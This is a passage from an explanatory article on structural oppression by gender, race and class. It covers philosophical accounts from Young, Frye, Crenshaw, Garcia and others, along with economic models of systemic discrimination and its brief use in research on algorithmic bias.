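# Structural oppression and AI systems that reproduce disadvantage by gender, race and class

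## What it means to call oppression structural

Structural oppression is group disadvantage that linked rules, practices and norms produce and maintain, whether or not anyone intends it. The idea took shape in the American social movements of the 1960s and 1970s, and feminist and political philosophers later developed it into a theory. It covers disadvantage by gender, race and class, among other divisions. It is broader than the everyday notion of discrimination, in which one person treats another badly out of prejudice. Since the late 2010s, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it to explain how software that helps make decisions about people, in areas such as health care and criminal justice, can leave disadvantaged groups worse off without being designed to.

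### From tyranny to everyday practice

"Oppression" traditionally means tyranny by a ruling group, often after a conquest. In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014, reprinted from a 1990 chapter), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young gives the Hebrews in Egypt and Black South Africans under apartheid as the model cases. Americans also readily applied the word to Communist states. Young observed that they seldom accepted it as a description of their own society, because in this usage oppression is something other people do.

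New Left movements changed the meaning of oppression. In the sense that Young attributes to them, a group can be oppressed by the ordinary practices of a liberal society whose members mean well. The causes lie in unquestioned habits and symbols, in the assumptions behind institutional rules, and in the combined effects of everybody following those rules. Removing the rulers or passing a few new laws would not end this kind of oppression, because the major economic, political and cultural institutions keep reproducing it.

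If oppression is structural, an oppressed group need not face a matching group of oppressors. Young describes most of the people who keep the pattern going as doing their jobs or living their lives. She accepts that identifiable individuals can still be to blame, as when someone deliberately beats a Black teenager in the street. She also holds that for every oppressed group, some other group is privileged in relation to it and so has an interest in things staying as they are.

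Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), draws the same contrast in her lecture notes *Oppression* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017). There is no tyrant under majority rule, but the majority can still make decisions that suit itself and burden the minority, even on matters as small as the design and placement of public toilets. Some theorists think the word "oppression" is now used too broadly. Jeff Spinner-Halev, for example, calls Young's notion of it too expansive and even contradictory.

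### The birdcage and the double bind

Young took part of her account from the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who described oppression as an enclosing structure of forces and barriers that tends to immobilise and reduce a category of people. *Oppression* (Frye, 1983) starts from the root "press". A thing in a press sits between forces that together hold it still. She argues that the everyday sign of such a position is the double bind, a situation with very few options, each of which carries a penalty. One of her examples is the expectation that oppressed people smile and be cheerful. A woman who complies signals that she accepts her situation, and nobody need take further notice of her. If she does not comply, others may find her bitter or difficult to work with, which can be enough for her to lose her livelihood.

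Frye uses a birdcage to explain why outsiders so often fail to see structural oppression. Someone who looks closely at one wire of the cage cannot understand why the bird does not fly around it. Inspecting every wire in turn does not help, because the bird is confined by the arrangement of the wires, which an observer has to step back to see. An investigator who examines barriers separately can therefore report accurately that each is harmless and still be wrong about the position of the person facing them.

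Frye applies this to the custom of men opening doors for women. On its own, the act removes an obstacle. But she notes that men laden with parcels do it for women who carry nothing, and that men don't offer similar help when there is laundry to do or a report to type at four in the morning. Against that background, she argues, the gesture conveys that women are incapable and that their real needs do not matter. Readers may well dispute her interpretation, and the dispute shows a difficulty with her method, which depends on someone deciding which facts belong together.

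To decide whether a barrier is oppressive, Frye asks who builds and maintains it, whose interests it serves, whether it belongs to a structure that confines some group, and whether the person it restricts is a member of that group. A rich man who breaks his leg skiing suffers, but his accident is not connected to other barriers. Traffic rules restrict all drivers for the benefit of all drivers. The boundary of a racial ghetto is a harder case because it limits people on both sides. It keeps some curious white people out and, Frye grants, harms their characters, but it combines with other barriers to hold down only the residents.

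Haslanger warns against taking the cage metaphor too literally, because people who suffer oppression usually have some options left. She focuses on how membership of a group places people in unjust relations that they cannot leave, or can leave only with great hardship. A sweatshop worker, for example, may resign at any time, but she stays because she has no other reasonable way to support her family.

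### Young's five forms of oppression

Young began with the groups that the movements named as oppressed, including women, Black Americans, American Indians, gay men and lesbians, old people, disabled people and the working class. She thought all of them were limited in their ability to develop and use their capacities and to express their needs. She found no more specific definition that fitted every group, and she thought the search for one had led to fruitless quarrels about whose oppression was the most fundamental. She instead proposed five forms of oppression. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains, any one of them is enough to make a group oppressed, and none ranks above the others.

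Exploitation is the steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to benefit another. Young writes that in most of the world's farming systems, men take the goods that women have produced to market and often keep the entire income.

Marginalisation affects people the system of labour cannot or will not use, such as workers who lose their jobs some years before retirement and never find work again. Young calls it perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression, because a group with no useful part in social life risks severe deprivation and even extermination.

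Powerlessness is the position of people who must take orders and rarely give any. Young applies the term to nonprofessional workers, who have little say over their own work and, as clients, often come under the authority of professionals outside it too. They also lack everyday respect, in that others do not expect to have to listen to them. Respect also depends on race and gender. Black professionals and female professionals often have to prove their standing before they get the respect that goes with it, while white working-class men often receive respect until their class becomes apparent.

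Under cultural imperialism, a dominant group's experience is treated as the norm. Members of other groups become invisible because nobody considers their perspective, but also conspicuous because stereotypes mark them as different. Haslanger's example is the standing of native Spanish speakers and Latino culture in the United States.

Violence is a form of structural oppression when it is a social practice that targets people because they belong to a group, as when strangers harass gay men on the street. It also harms members of the group who have never been attacked, because they live knowing that they might be.

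In this scheme, class oppression mainly takes the form of exploitation and powerlessness. Young credits Marx with explaining that classes can persist even where the law treats every worker as free to accept or refuse a contract, because owners keep part of the value that workers add. She keeps his idea of a transfer from workers to owners but sets aside the technical dispute over his theory of value. Unemployment also marginalises people. Women are exploited through unpaid housework and care, and in jobs such as nursing or waitressing that employers often underpay. They also face cultural imperialism where men's experience is treated as the general standard, and violence in the form of rape. Racial oppression can take all five forms. Young tentatively suggests that menial labour is a specifically racial form of exploitation. Porters, chambermaids and other menial workers raise the status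 of the people they serve, and in the United States this work fell largely to Black and Latino workers. By 1990 she thought that American racial oppression increasingly took the form of marginalisation instead.

Young grants that each of the five forms of oppression can involve an unfair distribution of goods, but she claims that a fairer distribution would not cure them. The economist John Roemer had defined exploitation in terms of distribution. By his definition, people are exploited if they expend more labour than is embodied in any bundle of goods they could receive in a feasible distribution of society's net product. Someone who works forty hours and could at best obtain goods that took thirty hours to make is therefore exploited. Young objects that such a definition describes an outcome but leaves out the process that produces it. If a government shared out all goods equally but left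 ownership, the division of labour and the right to make decisions unchanged, the benefits of some people's labour would immediately start flowing to others again, and in time this would restore the inequality.

In her argument about marginalisation, Young accepts that welfare payments relieve poverty, but says that claimants often have to submit to officials who enforce intrusive rules and presume to know what is good for them. She objects to this loss of privacy, respect and choice, not to dependence itself, since children, sick people and many others have a moral right to rely on someone. Even a comfortable income from a respectful agency would, she argues, leave people with "uselessness, boredom, and lack of self-respect", because they would still be shut out of organised work, where most of the activity that a society recognises takes place. Both this argument and the one about exploitation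 are philosophical, but the one about exploitation also contains an empirical prediction, that redistribution alone will not last, which Young supports with reasoning but no data.

### Institutional and interpersonal barriers

The five forms of oppression affect people through two kinds of barrier. Institutional barriers arise from the rules or routine practice of an organisation, a market or a state. Interpersonal barriers arise from how people treat one another, such as through stereotyping, contempt or harassment. Course notes on race and racism from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) cite the sociologist Tariq Modood's example of an institutional barrier, a policy that favours local people. The policy does not mention race, and there may be good reasons for it, but it puts other groups at a disadvantage if the local population happens to be mostly white.

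The philosopher David Estlund (2020) credits the idea of institutional racism to *Black Power*, a book by the activist Stokely Carmichael, later known as Kwame Ture, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton. Ture and Hamilton (1967) reserved the term individual racism for overt acts by individuals that cause death, injury or the destruction of property, and that a television camera can record. Institutional racism works through the established and respected forces of a society, and therefore attracts far less condemnation. When white terrorists bombed a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, and killed children, most of the country deplored it. But there was no comparable outcry, they wrote, over the five hundred Black babies who died in the city every year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical facilities. Similarly, the landlords, lenders and estate agents who keep Black families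 in slums provoke much less anger than a mob that stones a Black family out of a white neighbourhood.

Ture and Hamilton kept intention in the concept, defining racism as basing decisions and policies on race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group" and keeping control over it. Frye likewise says that white people planned the ghetto for their own benefit. Young is much more explicit that institutions can hold a group down even when nobody now has that purpose.

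*Black Power* explains more than either philosopher about how the two kinds of barrier support each other. Ture and Hamilton argued that institutional racism depends on a widespread sense among white people that their group ranks above Black people. "Respectable" citizens who would never plant a bomb still support the officials and institutions whose policies keep Black people poor, and the sense of rank makes the results look normal to them. Institutions also shape attitudes. Slavery was a legal institution, and it helped to fix a belief in white superiority that outlived abolition because, as the book puts it, racists did not believe in "paper documents". Frye similarly argues that segregation feeds unwarranted feelings of superiority in the white people who live outside the ghetto.

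A short dialogue in Frye's essay shows both barriers at once. A girl wants to become a secretary, not a seamstress. An adviser tells her that there is no secretarial work for Black people and that she should learn a skill to earn a living. The adviser may be fond of her and right about the labour market. But if she follows the advice, one fewer Black applicant will approach the offices, their staff will stay white, and the next adviser will have the same reason to give the same advice.

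### Groups, protected attributes and intersectionality

All of this presupposes an account of what a group is. Young defines a social group as a collective of people who differ from at least one other group in their cultural forms, practices or way of life. She contrasts it with an aggregate, which is any classification by a shared attribute, such as eye colour or make of car, and with an association, such as a club or a college, which people set up and join. The philosopher George Sher treated races and sexes as aggregates. He argued that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so singling out the conspicuous ones would be favouritism. Young replies that people find themselves already in these groups, partly because others have put them there, and do not experience membership as an incidental attribute. In Vichy France, for example, the authorities identified people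 as Jews who were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity. Many formed one only afterwards, based on how others had treated them. On Young's view, belonging to a social group does not in itself make people oppressed. She considered American Catholics a social group that was no longer oppressed.

Her definition relies on identity, and the Vichy case already fits it poorly, since the treatment came before the identity. In *Justice and the politics of identity*, Ferguson (2026) reads Young's work as offering a politics that stops defining groups by identity and concentrates on removing structural injustice. That reading suits the study of institutions better, because a hiring rule or a lending practice affects people the same way whether or not they feel any bond with the others it affects.

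The law uses a narrower concept, the protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on the basis of which the law restricts unequal treatment. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It does not list class, so the statute does not cover much of what Young describes. The list also makes it easy for courts to consider each attribute on its own, as if a person's race and sex were separate.

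In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) showed how treating race and sex separately harmed Black women. Her term for the problem, intersectionality, now refers to the claim that disadvantages combine, so nobody can infer the position of Black women by considering race and sex separately. Her main example is *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. In a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority system perpetuated the effects of past discrimination.

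The district court divided the plaintiffs' claim in two. General Motors had employed women for years before 1964, and although those women were white, the court concluded that there was no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. They answered that theirs was not purely a race claim, but the court refused to let them combine the two grounds. It reasoned that Congress had not meant to create a new class of "black women" with greater standing than a Black man, and that allowing one would open the way to new protected classes for every combination of existing ones. The court thus relied on the company's employment of white women to reject a claim about Black women. The case is also a clear example of an institutional barrier, since a seniority rule that does not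 mention race or sex can still pass an old exclusion on to people hired or laid off years later.

Other courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters* the plaintiff had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, and the judges doubted that she could represent white women, so they barred her from using the company's overall figures on men and women. The numbers for Black women alone were so small that promoting two of them would have produced the expected share of supervisors, and the court found no case to answer. In *Payne v Travenol* a court found extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant but confined the remedy to Black women because it feared that their interests conflicted with those of Black men.

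Crenshaw knew that she seemed to object both when courts treated Black women the same as other groups and when they treated them differently. She replied with the image of an intersection, which gave the concept its name. Traffic enters from all four directions, and a person standing there may be hit by a car from any of them, or from several at once. Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, often both together, and sometimes discrimination specific to Black women that is not the sum of the other two. She traced the courts' confusion to a "but for" test, which requires plaintiffs to show that they would have fared well but for their race, or but for their sex. Only someone with a single disadvantage can easily show that, so courts have based their understanding of sexism on the experience of white women and their understanding of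 racism on that of the most privileged Black people.

### The concept in computing

By the late 2010s, scholars of technology such as Safiya Noble, Virginia Eubanks and Ruha Benjamin had taken up these ideas. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of them researchers at the AI company DeepMind, drew on that work for the term "algorithmic oppression". The paper describes oppression as the unjust subordination of one social group and the privileging of another, maintained by a network of norms, laws, institutional rules, implicit biases and stereotypes. Oppression becomes algorithmic when automated, data-driven and predictive systems extend it. Like Young's and Frye's accounts, this definition traces the harm to the surrounding society and does not require anyone to act with malice. The paper quotes Benjamin's remark that the intention to deepen racial inequality used to be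 more explicit, whereas now "coded inequity" persists because the people who design and adopt such tools are not thinking carefully about systemic racism.

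## Whether oppression needs prejudiced people

On Young's account, well-meaning people can keep a group oppressed just by doing their jobs. Some philosophers doubt this, or doubt that "racism" is the right word for the result. The debate has mostly been about racism, and much of it concerns the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia's 1996 article "The Heart of Racism".

### Racism as ill will

Garcia wants a definition that fits ordinary usage and shows what is morally wrong with racism. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racism in the Heart* (2014), he defines racism as a vicious lack of concern or respect for people because of their assigned race. Someone who tries to injure people because of their race is racist, and so is someone who takes no care to avoid injuring them because their race makes their interests seem unimportant. For Garcia, the wrong lies in the attitude, so a person who hates others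 because of their race is racist even without acting on that hatred. A person can also be racially prejudiced without being racist, if the prejudice does not come from ill will.

Garcia holds that an institution's racism always derives from the racism of individuals. Matthew (2022), in *Against 'institutional racism'*, quotes his explanation that racist attitudes "infect" people's reasoning when they make and carry out an institution's policies. These attitudes may affect the institution's aims, methods, working assumptions or the side effects it tolerates. Garcia's examples include apartheid and the Black Codes, the laws with which Southern states restricted freed slaves after the American Civil War. He does not count a policy as racist if it harms a racial group but has no connection to racial ill will.

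Garcia nevertheless thinks that institutional racism can outlive most individual racism. Somebody may design a policy to disadvantage a racial group, and later officials may go on applying it without understanding it. His view therefore requires a prejudiced person at some point in the policy's history, but the officials who apply it today need not be prejudiced. Suppose two towns have the same housing rule, with the same effects. The founders of one adopted it to keep Black families out, and the founders of the other copied it from a manual. If nobody has since kept either rule out of ill will, only the first town's rule is racist on Garcia's account. That may be a fair way to judge the founders, but it makes little difference to a family that cannot get a house because of the rule.

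The philosopher Tommie Shelby replied in "Is Racism in the Heart?" (2002) that it is hard to identify an attitude as racist without mentioning beliefs. For instance, it is unclear what it would mean to hate someone just for being Black while believing nothing in particular about Black people. He also objected that Garcia's view obscures how people can be complicit in racial oppression without hatred. Shelby sees racism as an ideology, a body of belief that legitimises the subordination and exploitation of a race.

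Charles Mills (2003), in *"Heart" Attack*, likewise argued that racism does not require ill will. Garcia claimed that his account captured everyday usage and did not rely on belief, but Mills thought both claims were false. Mills offered no definition of his own, but suggested that the left's traditional structural analyses were better than Garcia's account.

One test of these positions is the colonial official who thinks another race inferior and sincerely rules it for its own good. Garcia answers that regarding people as inferior is itself a form of disregard, and that such rule is abusive paternalism. This keeps the official within Garcia's definition, but Garcia seems to concede much of what Shelby wanted, because the only fault in the official's heart is his belief that the other race is inferior. Sundstrom (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, reports that Garcia has since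 defended his account against Shelby, including against the charge that it wrongly separates intention from belief.

### Racism as distorted thinking

Jordan Scott, a philosopher then at Rutgers University, agrees with Garcia that something inside a person makes them racist, but disagrees about what it is. Scott (2025) argues in *Putting Racism Back in the Head* that people are racist to the extent that they hold attitudes about racial groups that distort how they think and feel about members of those groups. These attitudes can be beliefs, fears, desires or vague impressions, and how racist someone is depends on how many they hold and how significant each one is.

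Scott imagines a boxing coach who believes that Black men are disposed to violence, admires them for it, and treats Black teenagers at his gym with special warmth. He bears them no ill will and does not think them inferior, yet he seems racist, which is a problem for Garcia's account. A racist need not be irrational either, since someone who grows up in an isolated community, surrounded by misleading evidence, may reach racist beliefs by reasoning normally. If white supremacy had never spread beyond a few people, it would have supported no system of subordination, but those few would still have been racists, which is a problem for accounts like Shelby's.

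Scott thinks that bad effects alone don't make a person racist. A nervous white cyclist with poor balance keeps swerving onto the pavement and hitting pedestrians. All his victims are Black because he lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. He may be reckless, but he isn't racist, because he would have hit just as many people in a white neighbourhood.

Scott's view allows for institutional racism. Scott thinks we judge people first by their thoughts and feelings, because people think and feel, and judge institutions by their effects. An institution can therefore be racist because of its outcomes or because it contains enough racist people. This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict with structural theories, since a structural theorist can accept everything Scott says about the coach and the cyclist and still hold that a city's housing market is racist.

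### Whether unequal effects are enough

Shelby distinguishes two kinds of institutional racism. An institution is intrinsically racist because of its goals, its rules or the way it applies them. It is extrinsically racist if a race-neutral policy disproportionately harms an unfairly disadvantaged racial group. Matthew accepts the first kind. Scott does not dispute the second, but Matthew argues that nobody has explained what makes institutions of that kind racist.

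Disproportionate effects alone cannot make something racist. If a small asteroid destroys a part of town where a disadvantaged racial group mostly lives, the damage is disproportionate and bad, but no one would call the event racist. Matthew's other main example is "Ban the Box", a set of American measures that forbid employers to ask about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped to help Black men, who disproportionately have such records. The measures seem to have widened the employment gap instead, because employers without the information apparently began to treat race as a sign of a record. Matthew thinks it implausible to call a well-intentioned and arguably obligatory reform institutional racism.

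Matthew argues that adding a history of injustice does not fix the definition. In one example, a girl called Sally attends poor primary schools because of an injustice, then wins a place at a much better secondary school and falls steadily behind. Her new teachers perpetuate the injustice by marking her impartially against high standards, but it is not clear that they commit another. Similarly, Matthew holds that promotion by seniority may not be racist, even if an employer ought to prefer another system.

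These examples work better against the idea that a single rule is racist whenever its effects are unequal than against the claim that a set of institutions can oppress a group. The asteroid is not a social institution. The Ban the Box reform may be blameless, but the gap still comes from employers who judge applicants by race, in a society where Black men more often have criminal records. Frye used the birdcage to argue that inspecting one wire will not settle whether there is a cage. Matthew applies the objection to interlocking institutions too, but there it becomes largely an objection to the word "racist". Matthew grants that perpetuating an injustice can be wrong, and insists only that "institutional racism" should not become another name for racial injustice in general.

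Matthew's claim that disparities have many causes is better supported. Discrimination can produce them, but so can culture and geography. The economist Thomas Sowell has pointed out that groups also differ in median age, which affects their members' skill and job experience. The historian Ibram Kendi, by contrast, has argued that anyone who truly believes racial groups are equal must attribute disparities to discrimination. Matthew prefers the position of the economist Glenn Loury, who thinks that past injustice creates a presumption against indifference to present inequality. Loury acknowledges that an "epistemological fog" keeps anyone from tracing in detail how past events led to present arrangements.

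### Structures and the people in them

Haslanger (2015), in *Social structure, narrative and explanation*, holds that racism and sexism consist primarily in unjust, interlocking social structures rather than in what individuals do or think. She disagrees with Garcia, and in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements* (2017) she also objects to Shelby's emphasis on false beliefs. There she describes racism as practices, attitudes, social meanings and material conditions that reinforce one another.

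Matthew objects that structures are made of individual behaviour. Young herself described social structure as the accumulated result of masses of people pursuing their own projects, often without coordination. Matthew argues that contrasting "structural" causes with "individual" ones suggests a cause that would remain even if everybody behaved differently. The contrast also draws attention away from individual discrimination, which Matthew believes is still widespread, especially against Black people.

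In *Embodiment and Oppression* (2021), Erin Beeghly shares Haslanger's political aims but argues that Haslanger treats people as "nodes" in a structure and says too little about how they experience or resist oppression. Beeghly thinks this leads to a thin account of identity. Haslanger defines being Black as being subordinated because of bodily features that people take as signs of African ancestry. Beeghly cites the philosopher Janine Jones's reply that Black people often value being Black, and do not define themselves by their oppression. Beeghly also argues that a map of positions cannot explain why two people in the same position may act differently, since it leaves out their values and their willingness to take risks.

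Beeghly also draws on sociology to show that members of dominant groups take an active part in oppression, rather than just occupying positions in a social structure. Jennifer Mueller asked students to trace the wealth their families had passed down. One white student wrote that her family had no large ties to slavery, although it had owned slaves, and argued that slavery had mattered little to its wealth. Glenn Bracey, a Black sociologist and Evangelical Christian, visited mostly white Evangelical churches. At one, his host called him a godsend because the congregation had been praying for a man to be a father to a Black woman's son. At a prayer meeting in a private house, the hosts gave him a tour that included a bedroom full of Confederate memorabilia, and he left in fear. Bracey and Wendy Moore conclude that such "race tests" help keep churches segregated. The evidence shows people inventing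 interpersonal barriers that no institutional rule required, but because it comes from one teacher's students and one man's visits, it cannot show how much segregation or inequality such conduct explains.

Beeghly concludes that a theory of oppression has to cover both structures and lived experience. Haslanger could accept much of this, since her definition of racism includes attitudes and she allows that people resist. They disagree about whether first-person experience is part of the explanation or only something the explanation must allow for.

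### Telling an oppressive disparity from an innocent one

If unequal outcomes do not prove oppression, and oppression does not require a prejudiced person, we need another way to recognise it. Philosophers often test their proposals on the example of a couple called Larry and Lisa, which goes back to Susan Moller Okin's work. In Haslanger's version, as Matthew retells it, the two are equally talented, do comparable jobs at the same company for the same salary, and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby, but the company offers paid leave only to mothers, and they cannot afford for Larry to take unpaid leave. Lisa stays at home, becomes the main carer and returns to work on a more flexible schedule. Larry gains experience, earns more and ends up with more power in the marriage.

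If one extends Garcia's and Scott's accounts of racism to sexism, neither Larry nor Lisa is sexist. Garcia could still call the leave policy sexist, but only after finding contempt for women, or disregard for their interests, somewhere behind it.

Ann Cudd's test for oppression does not depend on anyone's attitudes. In *Analyzing Oppression* (2006), she defines oppression as "the existence of unequal and unjust institutional constraints" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). *Towards a Unified Theory of Oppression*, Bascara's doctoral thesis (2020), lists Cudd's four conditions: there is a harm, it falls on a social group that exists independently of the harm, another group benefits, and the harm comes about through coercion. Lisa's case meets the first three, because she loses pay and bargaining power as a woman and men as a group gain from the pattern. Coercion is harder to find,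 because nobody threatens her and she chooses sensibly among the options she has. Cudd answers that an institution is coercive if it "unfairly limits the choices of some group relative to others". By that definition, the leave policy coerces Lisa if it is unfair.

Cudd's account of coercion therefore depends heavily on the word "unfairly". Serene Khader makes this criticism in *Why is Oppression Wrong?* (2024), arguing that the account is really about equality or fairness. Bascara objects instead that poor people may have nothing in common as a group except the harm of being poor, in which case Cudd's second condition excludes them. This is a serious problem for any account meant to cover class.

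Haslanger separates two kinds of oppression. Agent oppression is a wrong that a person or group commits by misusing power over others, and Lisa's marriage has none when the story begins. In her notes for MIT OpenCourseWare, Haslanger writes that structural oppression exists where structures unjustly subordinate people because they belong to a particular group. Lisa's case qualifies, since the leave policy subordinates her because she is a mother. The test doesn't require a coercer or a group with an identity of its own, so it can include poor people. Bascara finds it too inclusive. Like Cudd's test, it also relies on a prior judgement about what is unjust.

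Frye, Young and Cudd all describe oppression as a loss of freedom, and Khader thinks this leads to a problem she calls the structure dilemma. Social structures work on people largely through ordinary upbringing, which restricts everyone. Children learn a language before they can consent to it, and adults are penalised for jumping a queue. If theorists count all such restriction as wrongful, they condemn most of social life, but if they count only the restrictions that some agent imposes, they leave out structural oppression.

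Lisa's case shows the difficulty. She has the option of paid leave and Larry does not, so counting options would make him the less free of the two. In a similar example from Khader's own life, an employer began to offer parental leave on condition that she declare herself "a primary parent". Circumstances may force Lisa to stay at home, but they also force Larry to go on working full time. The wrong might instead lie in Larry's new power to interfere in her life. Khader accepts that the gendered division of labour can give husbands such power, but points out that it also lowers women's pay and status, which would matter even if no husband could abuse his position.

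She proposes that oppression is wrong because it subordinates people for belonging to a group. Larry and Lisa are both steered into roles, but Lisa's role brings less money and standing, and the same thing happens to women generally. The proposal also covers a woman who never wanted a career, whereas a test based on frustrated wishes would not.

Kim notes in *Two Kinds of Structural Injustice* that men in the United States are about four times as likely as women to die by suicide. Ideals of masculinity that discourage men from asking for help contribute to this, and men who had attempted suicide told the sociologist Anne Cleary that they felt trapped. If oppression is a harmful, systematic restriction of a group's freedom, these men appear to be oppressed as men, which Frye expressly denied. Kim, like Khader, concludes that oppression is a matter of inequality, and the norms that harm men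 also accompany their dominance over women. But Kim criticises Khader for seeming to overlook that the lack of freedom is itself an injustice, even where it is not oppression.

The equality test also handles Sowell's example sensibly. If one group earns less only because its members are younger on average, the gap need not reflect any ranking of one group below another. But the test is still hard to apply, because someone has to decide which differences in pay, power and esteem amount to subordination, and find out whether group membership produces them. Khader describes the proposal as a sketch, not a full defence.

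### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Garcia accepts that a racist policy can go on working after the racists have gone. Young and Haslanger accept that structures exist only because people keep acting in certain ways. Sundstrom reports a similar point from Michael Hardimon, who warns against treating racism as essentially systemic because, although structures may come to operate independently of anyone's intentions, people design them and often run them. A gap in outcomes would not be sufficient proof of oppression for Matthew or under the three tests.

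Philosophers disagree about harm that has no bad attitude behind it. Amelia Wirts, whose work Sundstrom also summarises, calls the American criminal justice system racist because it operates "as if it were designed" to harm Black people disproportionately. Garcia doesn't think that is enough to make a system racist. Bascara takes a position between them, arguing that oppression always involves someone at fault. On this view, people have a duty to repair unjust institutions, and those who fail to do so are to blame whether or not they are prejudiced. This seems right when people know of the injustice and could do something about it. It also means that a finding of structural oppression need not accuse anybody of bigotry.

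The explanation of an inequality also affects the choice of remedy. Matthew varies the story of Larry and Lisa so that the company offers paid leave to both parents, but Larry believes in traditional gender roles. The problem then looks more individual than structural. This variation does not refute Haslanger, whose version shows that the same inequality can arise without such a belief. But extending paid leave to fathers would remove the barrier in her version and might change very little in Matthew's.

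## How disadvantage passes from one institution to the next

To choose a remedy for an inequality, we need to know which decisions produced it, and different institutions may have made those decisions years apart. A boy in a poor neighbourhood may attend a weak school, and police may stop him more often than they stop teenagers elsewhere. By the time he looks for work, he may have a short CV and a criminal record. An employer who treats him like anyone else with the same CV and record adds no discrimination, but still passes on any earlier unfairness.

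### From individual decisions to linked domains

Economists long studied discrimination as something that individuals decide to do. Gary Becker's theory of taste-based discrimination, from 1957, attributes it to a dislike of dealing with members of some group. In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow added statistical discrimination, in which an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be uses group membership as a guide. In *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, the sociologists Small and Pager (2020) urged economists to also study institutional discrimination, which can work through an organisation's practices or the law even if no one now decides to discriminate. They also argued that minor everyday slights can have large consequences. Their definition of racial discrimination, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Economists and Sociologists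 See Racial Discrimination Differently* (2020), covers differential treatment by race whether or not it is intentional.

In *The Race Discrimination System* (2012), the sociologist Barbara Reskin treats racial disparities as parts of one system, in which a disparity in one sector can spread to others and reinforce itself, regardless of intent. Joe and Clairece Feagin had named two such links in 1978. Side-effect discrimination crosses from one domain to another, as when people lose jobs because of unfair policing. In past-in-present discrimination, earlier discrimination causes disadvantage later. For example, American mortgage lenders once practised redlining, favouring white neighbourhoods over Black ones where borrowers were equally creditworthy, and the effects on family wealth still limit access to credit.

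The economists Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020) argue in *Race Discrimination* that their field has missed how disparities in one domain affect discrimination in others. They also caution that researchers know little about how much discrimination contributes to these disparities.

Three Federal Reserve economists studied American home loans from 2018 and 2019 and found far less racial discrimination than an earlier study had found in applications from 1990. Both studies controlled for applicants' credit scores and debts. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* reports the journalist Michael Hobbes's joke that racism disappears once researchers remove the influence of every other racist system. The controls are appropriate for testing whether lenders treat similar applicants alike, but misleading for measuring how much discrimination lies behind the gap in lending, since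 earlier discrimination may have lowered the credit scores. Economists call such variables "bad controls".

### Decisions as linked nodes

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) makes the sociologists' claim measurable. It models society as a network of nodes, each of which is a decision about a person, such as a school grade, a criminal charge or a job offer. The decision-maker sees the person's group and some other information, called the signal, and then acts. That action can affect other decisions about the person by changing their abilities or the evidence of those abilities.

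A researcher picks one decision to examine, the focal node, and chooses which other nodes to include. People enter this part of the network with a "reference qualification", which sums up what they already bring from outside it. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in a draft of *Systemic Discrimination*, then define three quantities:

- Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people with the same signal differently because of their group.
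- Total discrimination is the difference in average outcomes at the focal node between groups with the same reference qualification.
- Systemic discrimination is the part of that difference that would remain if the focal decision-maker applied one group's rule to everybody.

Suppose 100 white and 100 equally able Black applicants look for a first job, and 40 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants find one. When they all later apply for another job, employers call back 30% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without, whatever their race. Among the white applicants, 12 of the 40 with experience and 12 of the 60 without get a call, or 24% overall. Among the Black applicants, 6 of the 20 with experience and 16 of the 80 without get one, or 22% overall. The gap of 2 percentage points is entirely systemic. A researcher who sent the second group of employers pairs of CVs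 that were identical except for the name would find no discrimination.

The gap depends on how much a first job improves an applicant's chances of a callback in the second round. Here, the 20-point difference in experience is multiplied by the 10-point advantage that experience brings. If employers instead called back 60% of experienced applicants and 10% of the rest, the same discrimination in the first round would produce a 10-point gap in the second. Testing the two rounds separately would miss this, because neither test would measure how much experience raises the chance of a callback.

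The general formula is an identity. For people with reference qualification *y*, let μ(w, y) and μ(b, y) be the average outcomes of white and Black people at the focal node. Let μ̃(b, y) be the average outcome that Black people would have if the decision-maker applied the white rule to them. Then:

μ(w, y) − μ(b, y) = [μ(w, y) − μ̃(b, y)] + [μ̃(b, y) − μ(b, y)]

The left side is total discrimination. The first bracket on the right is systemic discrimination and the second is average direct discrimination.

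Suppose employers in the second round also discriminate, calling back only 28% of experienced and 14% of inexperienced Black applicants. The Black callback rate falls to 16.8%, so total discrimination is 7.2 points. If employers had treated Black applicants the same as white applicants with the same experience, the rate would have been 22%, so 2 of the 7.2 points are systemic and 5.2 are direct.

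The calculation can instead apply the rule for Black applicants to the white applicants. Their callback rate would then be 19.6%, which makes 2.8 points of the gap systemic and 4.4 direct. The two calculations give different results because experience now helps Black applicants more than white ones. Bohren and colleagues allow either calculation, or the average of the two.

### Which decisions to include

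An invented medical case shows how much the measured disparity depends on the choice of nodes. A nurse records a patient's history, and a doctor then decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer. One economist gives doctors identical files on Black and white patients and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often for the white patients. Another has Black and white patients tell the nurse identical histories. Doctors then recommend screening more often for the white patients, because nurses describe their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds that doctors recommend screening much more often for the white patients. Black patients are less likely to know about cancer in their families, because their parents and grandparents saw doctors less often.

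All three findings can be true at once. The doctors partly correct for the nurses' bias, which looks like discrimination against white patients in a study of the doctors alone.

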